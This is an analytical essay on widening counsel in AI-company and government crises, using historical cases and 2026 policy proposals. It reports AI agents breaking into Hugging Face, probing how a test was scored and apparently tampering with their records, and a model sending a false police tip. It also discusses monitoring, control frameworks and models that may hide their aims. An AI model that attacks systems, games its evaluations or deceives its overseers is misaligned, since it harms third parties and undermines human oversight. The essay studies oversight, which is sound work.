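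Three days after the first disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety researchers wanted far more detail. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, had posted a list of 13 points to explore. By the end of the month, Greenblatt was working inside OpenAI's offices as one of three outside investigators. A company that was shutting out critics would be unlikely to give that access to someone who had just publicly asked it awkward questions.

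OpenAI had limited choice about disclosure because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face might well have named it. OpenAI's decision to invite outsiders in was more clearly voluntary.

### What the outside investigators could examine

The other two investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. They spent six days at OpenAI in total and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

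The visit gave OpenAI advice it could not have given itself. In its first statement, OpenAI said its models had gone after the solutions to the test, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. An outside view is useful in a crisis only if it can differ from the company's own.

However, the investigators studied the agents and not the managers. OpenAI set the period they covered, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the training incidents in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its repair plans. METR therefore could not establish why earlier warnings had gone no further, which matters most for judging whether decision-making narrowed.

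OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the published report except the general scope and terms. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But an adviser who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. METR admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some judgment calls during drafting and editing, though it stood by its findings.

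Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's account still left out the exact instructions researchers had given the agents. Hugging Face had already published a more technical account that included lines of code. OpenAI therefore disclosed a lot, but selectively, and it disclosed more about what the models had done than about how people had handled the warnings.

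#### Who can now stop a test

OpenAI describes its new incident process as "centralizing," but the changes constrict control over some decisions and delegate others. The company is writing common rules for when staff must report a concern, which teams must take part and who may restart a test. For the most severe alerts, however, it expects the responders on duty to pause the activity themselves if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

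A junior responder can therefore stop work, while the rules for doing so become more uniform. This makes sense if executives are slow to reach, and it differs from the arrangement in June, when on-call staff advised letting the test continue. It is unclear whether responders would stop an expensive project during a race with a rival, because OpenAI adopted the rule after a serious embarrassment, when the case for caution was unusually easy to make.

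### One company pauses and another declines

OpenAI also halted some of its most valuable work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication. The new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

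Part of the reason was Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the main attack. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Under its safety framework, first published in 2023, OpenAI had to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of hacking risks. OpenAI followed the framework but also decided that it was no longer enough and began to revise it, which is good evidence that the company was not blindly relying on a familiar plan.

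OpenAI's case gives some support to the theory's prediction about internal failures. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other people who had led work on safety or alignment. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, staff had some influence over executives' decisions. But Axios does not give each person's reason for leaving, so the departures may have had little to do with the incident. Either way, they left OpenAI's leaders with fewer experienced safety advisers when they needed them.

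Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that the safeguards described in a 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. In February, it had dropped a promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of controlling it. In its revised policy, the company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

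That reasoning shows how a commercial rival can influence a safety decision. Removing the promise gave Anthropic's leaders more discretion, which could concentrate control if they used it without much advice. But it did not commit them to continuing, and in November the company delayed training its next model. The February change is also poor evidence of rigidity, because Anthropic gave a considered argument for it and no particular scare is known to have prompted it.

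### Anthropic's report on real websites

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. It described these in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," according to Fortune.

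The two-month figure combines detection and reporting, so it doesn't show how long each took. If nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip for most of that time, its monitoring was inadequate. If staff noticed early and executives waited to tell the police, that would be restriction of information, possibly because of lawyers or a fear of bad publicity.

Suspending internet access was a familiar kind of response, but it suited the problem because the harm had occurred through live websites. Anthropic suspended access for every internal evaluation, not just the tests that had gone wrong. This made its testing somewhat less realistic, but the broad restriction was reasonable because Anthropic could reverse it later and did not yet know how many similar failures it had missed.

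### What outsiders get to see

In the 2026 incidents, the companies supplied most of the evidence about their own conduct, and a company is more likely to publish a case that it handled well. To illustrate with invented numbers, if developers had 20 serious incidents in a year, they might consult widely in ten, of which eight become public, while a few executives keep the other ten to themselves, of which only two become public. Outsiders judging by the ten public incidents would conclude that companies consulted widely 80 percent of the time, when the true figure was 50 percent.

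Leaks distort the picture in the other direction. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's code red comes from an internal memo and from unnamed employees, who are more likely to tell a reporter about an argument than about a friendly, uneventful meeting. The accounts of the Hugging Face incident come mainly from OpenAI's own publications and an investigation it invited. OpenAI seems to have become more closed when competing with Google and more open after its own failure, but this contrast may partly reflect the difference in sources. A leaked account of the July incident might include engineers whom managers had ignored, and OpenAI's official account of the December code red sounds much more orderly than the leaked one.

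More incident reports would be of limited help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehavior by major developers' AI agents and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. But a count of incidents does not show who advised against continuing or which options managers rejected. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring developers to report, among other things, their procedures for deciding whether to use a model more widely inside the company. Even those reports would describe the official procedure, which frightened executives might bypass.

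The evidence also comes overwhelmingly from two American companies. Accounts of Google's code red describe a merger and new products but not whom Pichai consulted, and they are of little use in predicting how Google DeepMind would handle a dangerous model now. There is even less evidence about Chinese developers. DeepSeek appears here only as the rival that set off one of OpenAI's earlier code reds, and we can learn nothing about DeepSeek's managers from that episode. The lack of evidence is no reason to think that Google DeepMind or DeepSeek would consult more or less widely than OpenAI or Anthropic did.

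## What has kept counsel wide in other crises

Governments, airlines and hospitals have tried to stop leaders from hearing too little in an emergency. Some of their methods clearly change how people behave. There is much less evidence that they improve results, and nobody designed them for a new, secret emergency that could last months.

### Kennedy after the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy's advisers had kept their doubts to themselves because, according to PA Times, they did not want to seem soft or disloyal to the team. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who attended the meetings, believed that Kennedy would have asked for another plan if one person had argued against the invasion.

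Kennedy ordered a review and changed how his top advisers worked. Each was now supposed to question the whole plan, not just the part that concerned their own department. In October 1962, after American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, he assembled a group of advisers known as ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council.

Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) describes how 18 people debated the response on October 19 while Kennedy was away campaigning. They included Dean Acheson, who had left office as secretary of state almost ten years earlier, and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow. Several wanted an air strike on the missiles, and others a naval blockade. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that the decision belonged to the president and that the group's job was to give him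 fully prepared alternatives. One team then planned a blockade while another planned an air strike, and they met again that afternoon to criticize each other's work.

The criticism changed the blockade plan. Thompson, for example, pointed out that Moscow would need 24 hours after the announcement to send instructions to its ship captains. During the afternoon, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the military representatives came to accept that an air strike could still follow if a blockade failed. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, noticed this shift and by evening firmly favored starting with a blockade. But the group spent about two hours on the blockade and little more than half an hour on the air strike.

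#### Historians' doubts

Although the president was absent, people in the room knew his opinion. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19* records General Maxwell Taylor telling the other military chiefs at nine that morning that the president preferred a blockade. Robert Kennedy and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had each spoken to the president before the debate and told the group so. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy library, writes on History News Network that the president met the military chiefs that day to reveal a decision, not to consult them. If so, the two teams were testing a choice he had largely made. Such a test can still be useful because it may expose a fatal flaw.

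The popular picture of ExComm as a gathering of equals comes from Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*. White (2007), in *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, corrects it using transcripts and minutes. Robert Kennedy at first argued for invading Cuba. McNamara introduced the idea of a blockade, and George Ball, a State Department official, compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor. Two days later Robert Kennedy told the president that Ball had a good point, and then began using the comparison himself. White's version makes Robert Kennedy look less wise, but it is better evidence for wide counsel, because someone very close to the president changed his mind after listening to a colleague.

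Stern is harsher in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, writing that the tapes contradict the claim in Robert Kennedy's memoir that everyone spoke as equals, and that Robert Kennedy stayed hawkish throughout. Historians also disagree about Thompson, the group's specialist on the Soviet Union. In *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Welch and Blight (1987) think he was the only member who judged the Soviet position accurately, while Stern calls his advice erratic and contradictory.

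The last big decision involved far fewer people. On October 27, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey in return for withdrawing Soviet missiles from Cuba. Stern reports that almost all of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to refuse, and that Kennedy secretly accepted. Robert Kennedy delivered the offer to the Soviet ambassador that evening, and nobody told Taylor or Paul Nitze, both members of ExComm, about the meeting. President Kennedy had also arranged a fallback in which the head of the United Nations would publicly propose the trade. As far as Rusk knew, only three people were aware of it. Welch and Blight think the president bypassed ExComm partly because it would not agree to a trade.

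A wide group therefore helped decide on the blockade, but a tiny one made the trade that ended the crisis, against the wide group's advice. This makes the missile crisis an awkward example to cite in favor of consulting more people, though Kennedy had at least heard the case against the trade before overriding it.

Kennedy also made dissent riskier. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as virtually the only adviser who had urged Kennedy to consider a trade. Afterward, Kennedy secretly edited a magazine article that portrayed Stevenson as an appeaser, to hide that he himself had made the trade. Officials who believed the article would have learned that unpopular advice can ruin a reputation.

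An AI company could copy the two-team method in an afternoon. It would suit a choice with a few clear options, such as whether to keep using a model that staff suspect of deception, but would help less if nobody knew the options. The chief executive would also have to avoid revealing which option they preferred, which Kennedy apparently failed to do for even a few days.

### Whether a better process gives better results

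Testing whether good procedures lead to good outcomes requires comparing several crises. In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) looked for seven symptoms of defective decision-making in how American presidents handled 19 crises after the Second World War. When there were more symptoms, the outcome tended to be worse for American interests and more likely to increase international conflict. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) objected that new evidence on the Cuban missile crisis showed their sources to be incomplete. Because that crisis was the best documented of the 19, their ratings of the others may be even less reliable.

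Schafer and Crichlow studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002). They rated the decision process themselves from case histories and surveyed 21 foreign policy experts to rate the outcomes. How leaders structured the group and how the group handled information were both related to the outcome. Features of the situation had very little effect on the outcome or on how well the group handled information. That is encouraging, because leaders usually have more control over how they organize their advisers than over which emergencies they face. It also fits poorly with the idea that threatening circumstances by themselves make people use information badly.

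Neither study shows that better procedures caused the better outcomes. A capable president may run good meetings and also make good choices for other reasons. Historians who know that a crisis ended well may describe the meetings more favorably.

### Real and assigned dissent

On October 19, the group sent Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general, to visit the air strike team and possibly act as a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against a plan. Leaders like this device because it takes little effort and does not require them to find anyone who disagrees. Experiments suggest that a devil's advocate is a weak substitute for someone who really opposes the plan.

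The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes one of these experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants had to decide how much compensation to award in a case. Each learned that two other people shared their preference for a low amount. In one version a third person agreed, and in the others that person argued for a high amount. Some participants believed the dissenter meant it, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written the dissenter's arguments in advance, so they were the same for both groups.

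Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate had mostly led them to think of more support for what they already believed, rather than to consider other sides of the question. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested whether dissent changes the information groups look for, using 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations in groups of three. In some groups all three members favored the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tended to look for information that supported their favorite option, and real disagreement prevented this better than a devil's advocate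 did. Groups' confidence in their choice helped explain the effect. The participants were closer to real decision-makers than students are, but they faced no threat.

In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that debated two opposing plans, but they took longer to finish. The sample was small. In a takeoff, the extra time could matter as much as the better assumptions.

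The obvious lesson for an AI company is to keep people who really disagree and let them see the evidence. That may be difficult by the time a crisis starts. OpenAI had lost several of its safety leaders by August 2026, and asking someone who stayed to argue their position would not replace their disagreement. Judging from experiments on people, an AI system told to attack the company's plan would have the same weakness as a human devil's advocate, because everyone would know that it would defend the plan if asked. It would still be useful if it found a specific error.

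People who sincerely disagree can also come to be treated as if dissent were their assigned role. George Ball later argued against escalating the war in Vietnam, and President Johnson's circle came to treat him as its official devil's advocate, listening politely and then carrying on as before. Something similar could happen to a company's head of safety during a six-month takeoff if colleagues learned to expect an objection at every meeting and stopped paying attention to its substance.

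#### Multiple advocacy

The political scientist Alexander George wanted presidents to hear several real advocates instead of a single critic. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) argues that the leader must make sure someone argues for each serious option. The leader must also make up for differences in the advocates' resources, because an agency with a large staff can otherwise defeat a better idea from a small one, and must look for faults in the process and correct them before they affect the decision.

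George wanted the national security adviser to manage this process, but not to give policy advice, speak for the government in public, protect the president's political interests or carry out decisions. Someone who did those things would no longer be a fair manager. ExComm fell well short of this standard because Bundy, the national security adviser, also led the air strike team.

Thirty years later, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) reviewed the research and found that practices associated with multiple advocacy had improved policymaking and uncovered avoidable errors, and that devil's advocates had also helped somewhat. But presidents had used multiple advocacy unevenly, which made it hard to evaluate. There is no comparison of presidents who used it with otherwise similar presidents who did not.

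Adding advocates can also make decision-making worse. Mintz and Wayne's *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making* describes groups whose members hold such different views that they fall into conflict and confusion. Leaks are another symptom, and the one a leader in a takeoff would fear most.

George's second task is probably the most useful for AI companies. If the team that wants to continue training has thousands of chips and the team that suspects the model of deception has a few, the second team will have weaker evidence even if it is right. Giving it more computing power and earlier access to the model would help more than inviting it to speak. Finding a neutral manager would be harder, because nearly everyone senior at a frontier developer has a stake in its progress.

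### What flight crews practice

In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. Other members of the crew knew that fuel was running low and mentioned it, but they did not press the point hard enough. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. After accidents like this, airlines adopted crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, question one another and divide up the work. The details vary by airline, but the rules for speaking up generally work like this:

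1. Anyone who notices a danger says so, whatever their rank. They may start with a question, and they become more direct if nothing changes.
2. The captain has to answer. Carrying on in silence is not an acceptable response.
3. If the captain ignores repeated warnings about an immediate danger, the other pilot takes the controls.
4. In all other cases the captain still makes the final decision.

Crews also agree on who will fly the plane while someone else works on the fault, so that one problem does not absorb everyone's attention. The captain's authority stays largely intact, but junior crew now have a duty to speak and the captain has a duty to reply.

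The best measurements come from hospitals, which borrowed the training from airlines. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined 20 studies of medical teams in acute care. It measured effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The last column converts these figures on the assumption that scores are normally distributed.

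| What the training affected | Size of effect (standard deviations) | Share of untrained people whom the average trained person would outscore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 1.05 | 85 percent |
| Attitudes | 0.22 | 59 percent |
| Behavior | 1.25 | 89 percent |

The effect on behavior is very large for a training program, but O'Dea and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether patients did better or whether the effects lasted, and they called for more robust study designs. An earlier review, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), covered 28 published evaluations in aviation, medicine and other fields and concluded that the training's true impact was still unknown, even in aviation. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft and navigation could account for much of that.

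Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, argue that this kind of training can reduce the rigidity that Staw and colleagues predicted. They base this on a synthesis of earlier theory and results, not on a new test. One possible explanation, though it is an inference, is that threatened people fall back on what they have practiced. If a team has practiced raising and answering objections, objecting could become the familiar response.

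It also means a team could rehearse the conversation without knowing what the emergency would be. A chief executive can practice answering a warning about a model failure without having seen that kind of failure. This matters because Plotnick and Turoff (2014), in *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, conclude that learned responses often work badly when a threat is large and new. A rehearsed duty to reply would probably still be useful in a takeoff, even if a rehearsed technical fix turned out to be wrong.

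Other parts of the method transfer poorly to AI development. Pilots can see the same fuel gauge, and they find out within minutes who was right. A researcher who thinks a model is hiding its aims may have only ambiguous evidence, and could repeat the warning for months. The researcher also can't take over the controls as a copilot can. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, under which responders pause an activity themselves, but this suits a sudden incident better than a slow argument about whether to build the next model.

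### Letting the person who knows decide

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that ran dangerous operations with very few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. They called these high-reliability organizations. An aircraft carrier has a strict hierarchy, but even the most junior sailor on deck who sees a danger can stop a landing. The officers in charge respond first and ask about it afterward.

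When work on the ship speeds up, decisions move to whoever knows most about the immediate problem, regardless of rank. They move back up the ranks when the pace slows. In some emergencies, the crew instead follows roles it has agreed on and practiced in advance. The ship can therefore switch between centralized and decentralized decision-making within a day, and the sailors understand which arrangement applies.

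People also have to feel safe reporting their own mistakes. On the carrier *Carl Vinson*, a seaman reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted planes in the air to bases on land while the crew searched. The next day the seaman received a formal commendation. Stevenson's treatment after the missile crisis would have taught people that speaking up was unsafe.

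The evidence for these practices is mostly descriptive. Researchers chose organizations that already had good safety records, so they cannot easily show which habits produced those records. An accident-prone organization might have had many of the same habits. Plotnick and colleagues think high-reliability principles can also reduce rigidity, but they again base this on a synthesis.

Aircraft carriers launch and land planes thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, so the crew learns who can be trusted with which problem. A frontier developer changes its most important technology several times a year and would change it faster in a takeoff. Secrecy is another obstacle. Everyone on a flight deck can see an approaching plane, but a company that shows test results to only 40 people excludes nearly everyone else who could have called a halt, because employees can't use their right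 to stop a test if they don't know it is happening.

Rewarding people who report their own errors transfers much more easily to AI companies. A company could start tomorrow at very little cost. The practice might have helped OpenAI's early warnings of May 2026 reach its leaders, although nobody has shown that fear of blame held the warnings back.

### Using the institutions that already exist

Most of these methods concern a single room or team. A takeoff would also involve agencies, companies and foreign governments that have to contact one another quickly. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, compares three crises to see when governments manage to cooperate.

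In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to rescue banks. They could act quickly because they already had legal authority and experts, and because they broadly understood how the panic was spreading. Governments came to coordinate mainly through the G20, a group of large economies. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, even though the crisis had harmed them too. Regulators later began to score the world's largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a set threshold automatically gets closer supervision. This threshold is a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that sets off a stated action.

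The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and badly disrupted British hospitals. Britain's recently created National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response with private companies, largely through informal contacts, and its technical reputation helped people accept its lead. An independent researcher stopped the attack from spreading by buying a domain name. Informal networks can be quick, but they reach only their members, and some hospital organizations shut down their own systems because central advice had not come early enough.

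Of these crises, COVID-19 was handled worst. The World Health Organization could advise governments but not make them act, and countries adopted very different policies. Politicians and the public disputed where the virus came from and which experts to believe. The official death toll exceeds seven million, yet Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the pandemic produced few lasting institutions or procedures for handling similar threats.

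Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises speed up the use of existing laws, forums and emergency procedures but rarely create new ones from nothing. They studied only three cases, picked to illustrate different kinds of response, and asked what leads to lasting international rules rather than whether leaders heard good advice. They partly credit concentrated authority for the success in 2008, so their paper supports preparing institutions more than it supports consulting widely.

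The US order against Fable 5 fits their conclusion, because officials used export controls, which were ready. CISA also existed, but it had been weakened and had little influence. Officials may not use an institution that exists only on paper, and one that is ready may still let a minister act alone. Preparing a procedure in advance widens counsel only if the procedure brings in people who would otherwise be left out.

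Secrecy makes early preparation especially important, because approving someone for a high-level security clearance often takes months. If a president decided in the second week of a takeoff to consult an outside scientist without one, the clearance might come too late for the scientist to advise on the decision. Leaders could mostly consult only people who had been cleared, briefed and given a number to call before the crisis began.

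## Rules and bodies prepared for a fast AI takeoff

By December 2026, companies and governments had set up or proposed many arrangements for a crisis involving advanced AI. Most either require a developer to report what has happened or let outsiders examine its models. Hardly any require a chief executive or president to hear from anyone else before deciding, which would be the most direct protection against narrowed decision-making.

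| Arrangement | Who sets it in motion | What it requires | Speed | Who can set it aside | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports, California (SB 53) | The developer | A report to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | Nobody at the company; only the attorney general can sue | In force |
| Incident reports, New York (RAISE Act) | The developer | A report to the state | 72 hours | Nobody at the company; the attorney general can sue | Starts in January 2027 |
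| Whistleblower protection (SB 53) | An employee who works on serious risks | No retaliation, and an anonymous channel inside the company | Monthly updates to the employee | Nobody at the company | In force |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer that invites them | Access much like an employee's | Continuous | The developer | Anthropic has begun |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its trustees | Trustees elect most of Anthropic's directors | No fixed time | Open to amendment | Exists |
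| OpenAI's safety framework | OpenAI's staff and leaders | Stronger safeguards or slower development at set thresholds | Urgent review possible | OpenAI's leaders, under board oversight | In force, under revision |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | No use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | Starts when training ends | Anthropic | An experiment |
| Three bills in Congress | A new federal regulator | Evaluations, and a power to block dangerous models | Up to 18 months to start, in one bill | Depends on the final text | None is law |
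| US–China incident channel | Either government | Communication about AI incidents | No response time announced | Either government, by not answering | Agreed in September |
| Manchester Compact | Governments that join | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Not settled | Not settled | A British proposal for 2027 |

### Getting information out of a company

SB 53 and the RAISE Act counter restriction of information by requiring developers to report serious incidents. The reporting deadlines in both laws depend on the company recognizing what has happened. OpenAI took more than a week to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and a 15-day deadline counted from then would have fallen in August. The company disclosed the incident publicly well before that, so the deadline would not have made it disclose any sooner.

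SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. The definition covers injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably have counted only if the agents' tampering with their records met the test for deception.

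Large developers must also send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, each summary would cover as much progress as now takes two and a half years. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standard reports on how much AI research is automated and how fast AI is improving. Officials could use these reports to see that a takeoff was starting before anything went wrong.

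#### Employees who want to warn someone

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a developer whose new model speeds up research tenfold. A few employees think the company's leaders will let the model do research that endangers national security. They could warn the government, but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

SB 53 partly addresses this problem by protecting employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting and brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter. An engineer who found the same danger while doing other work might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

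Wasil and colleagues recommend a government hotline staffed by people who would recognize an AI emergency. They also want an agency to interview developers' employees regularly, as inspectors do in nuclear security and aviation. Employees who are merely uneasy can tell an interviewer who asks, without having to decide to become whistleblowers, as they would before calling a hotline.

#### Evaluators with a desk in the building

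Embedded evaluators work inside a company but do not report to its managers. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted one reason for having them: in the company's lengthy safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by late November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026).

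Other companies have made weaker promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary White House agreement in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the agreement binding.

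A company that invites an evaluator can also ask it to leave, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. METR acknowledged this pressure after its visit to OpenAI. Chan and colleagues point to two kinds of inspector whose access doesn't depend on goodwill, those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and those of the federal office that supervises national banks. Permanent inspectors would also be useful in a takeoff because they would already know the staff and the systems when a warning came, so consulting them would take minutes.

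#### Secrets that officials hold

Companies also need information from governments. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes the June dispute over Fable 5 as a "pickup game" in which officials and executives made up the rules as they went, without agreed facts. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body where intelligence agencies and developers would share classified information about who might misuse AI and how.

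The center would partly solve the problem of slow security clearances. Hersman expects the number of cleared people at AI companies to stay small, so she proposes a core group of cleared experts, one-time briefings for others when needed, and less secret versions of reports. She also notes that export control law can expose a company to penalties for passing on a finding that might help someone make a weapon, so its lawyers may advise it to tell nobody.

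Hersman wants a ban on using the shared information to punish companies. This would encourage them to speak up, but it could also stop officials from acting on a danger they had been told about. A narrower ban might work better if it ruled out fines for past mistakes but still let the government stop a continuing danger.

### Giving more people a say

Reports and evaluators can give leaders more information without changing who makes the decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to change who makes them. Its trustees elect a majority of the board and may not directly hold company stock. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure*, that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost all other matters.

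The trust works slowly. Trustees choose directors, directors supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive decides whether to start a training run. This may be adequate for replacing a reckless leader over several months, but it would be of little use when a decision must be made within hours, unless the directors had agreed beforehand that certain decisions need their approval. OpenAI has a more direct check, a board safety committee that can stop the release of a model. In a takeoff, though, the most important decisions would be about what a model does inside the company before any release.

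#### The bills in Congress

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three proposals would each create a regulator in the US Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
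- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing a takeoff because it covers what happens inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. In Chan and colleagues' growth model, if Congress passed the bill on the day AI took over all AI research, progress would be ten times as fast before most of the bill applied.

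A power to block models could end up with very few people. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's condition that the government use such a power through a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports giving the government this power but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. Although a defined process can't settle whether a model is dangerous, it can still specify who must see the evidence and who must sign the order.

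Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. If a president loses interest in a danger, states can still scrutinize it. Lawsuits are much too slow to guide a decision during a takeoff, though the prospect of one may make an executive listen to a warning.

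#### Britain's Cabinet committee

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, also proposes a Manchester Compact among governments on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will seek support for the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, published by Business Quarter in December, reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill.

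One worry about governments in a takeoff is that each minister might treat the problem as someone else's. The committee addresses this by giving ministers a place to meet and making one person responsible for calling them together. Whether it also widens the range of advice they hear depends on who attends besides ministers and whether anyone except the prime minister can call an urgent meeting.

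### Safety frameworks and their exceptions

The leading developers' safety frameworks require the company to add safeguards or slow down when a model reaches a stated level of ability. These triggers help keep staff from falling back on familiar responses, because staff choose the action in advance, before they are tired or afraid, and don't have to argue for it over carrying on as usual.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns an internal safety group to review evidence and recommend safeguards. The company's leaders make the decisions, and the board's safety committee oversees them. An emergency clause lets staff ask for an urgent review if a severe risk develops quickly, and the head of the safety group is then supposed to arrange an immediate response with the company's leaders. This is sensible, but it means the fewest people handle the most urgent cases. The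 clause would be safer if it also required the company to call a named outsider.

#### When a rival is less careful

Frameworks may also let developers respond to competitors. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it will not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

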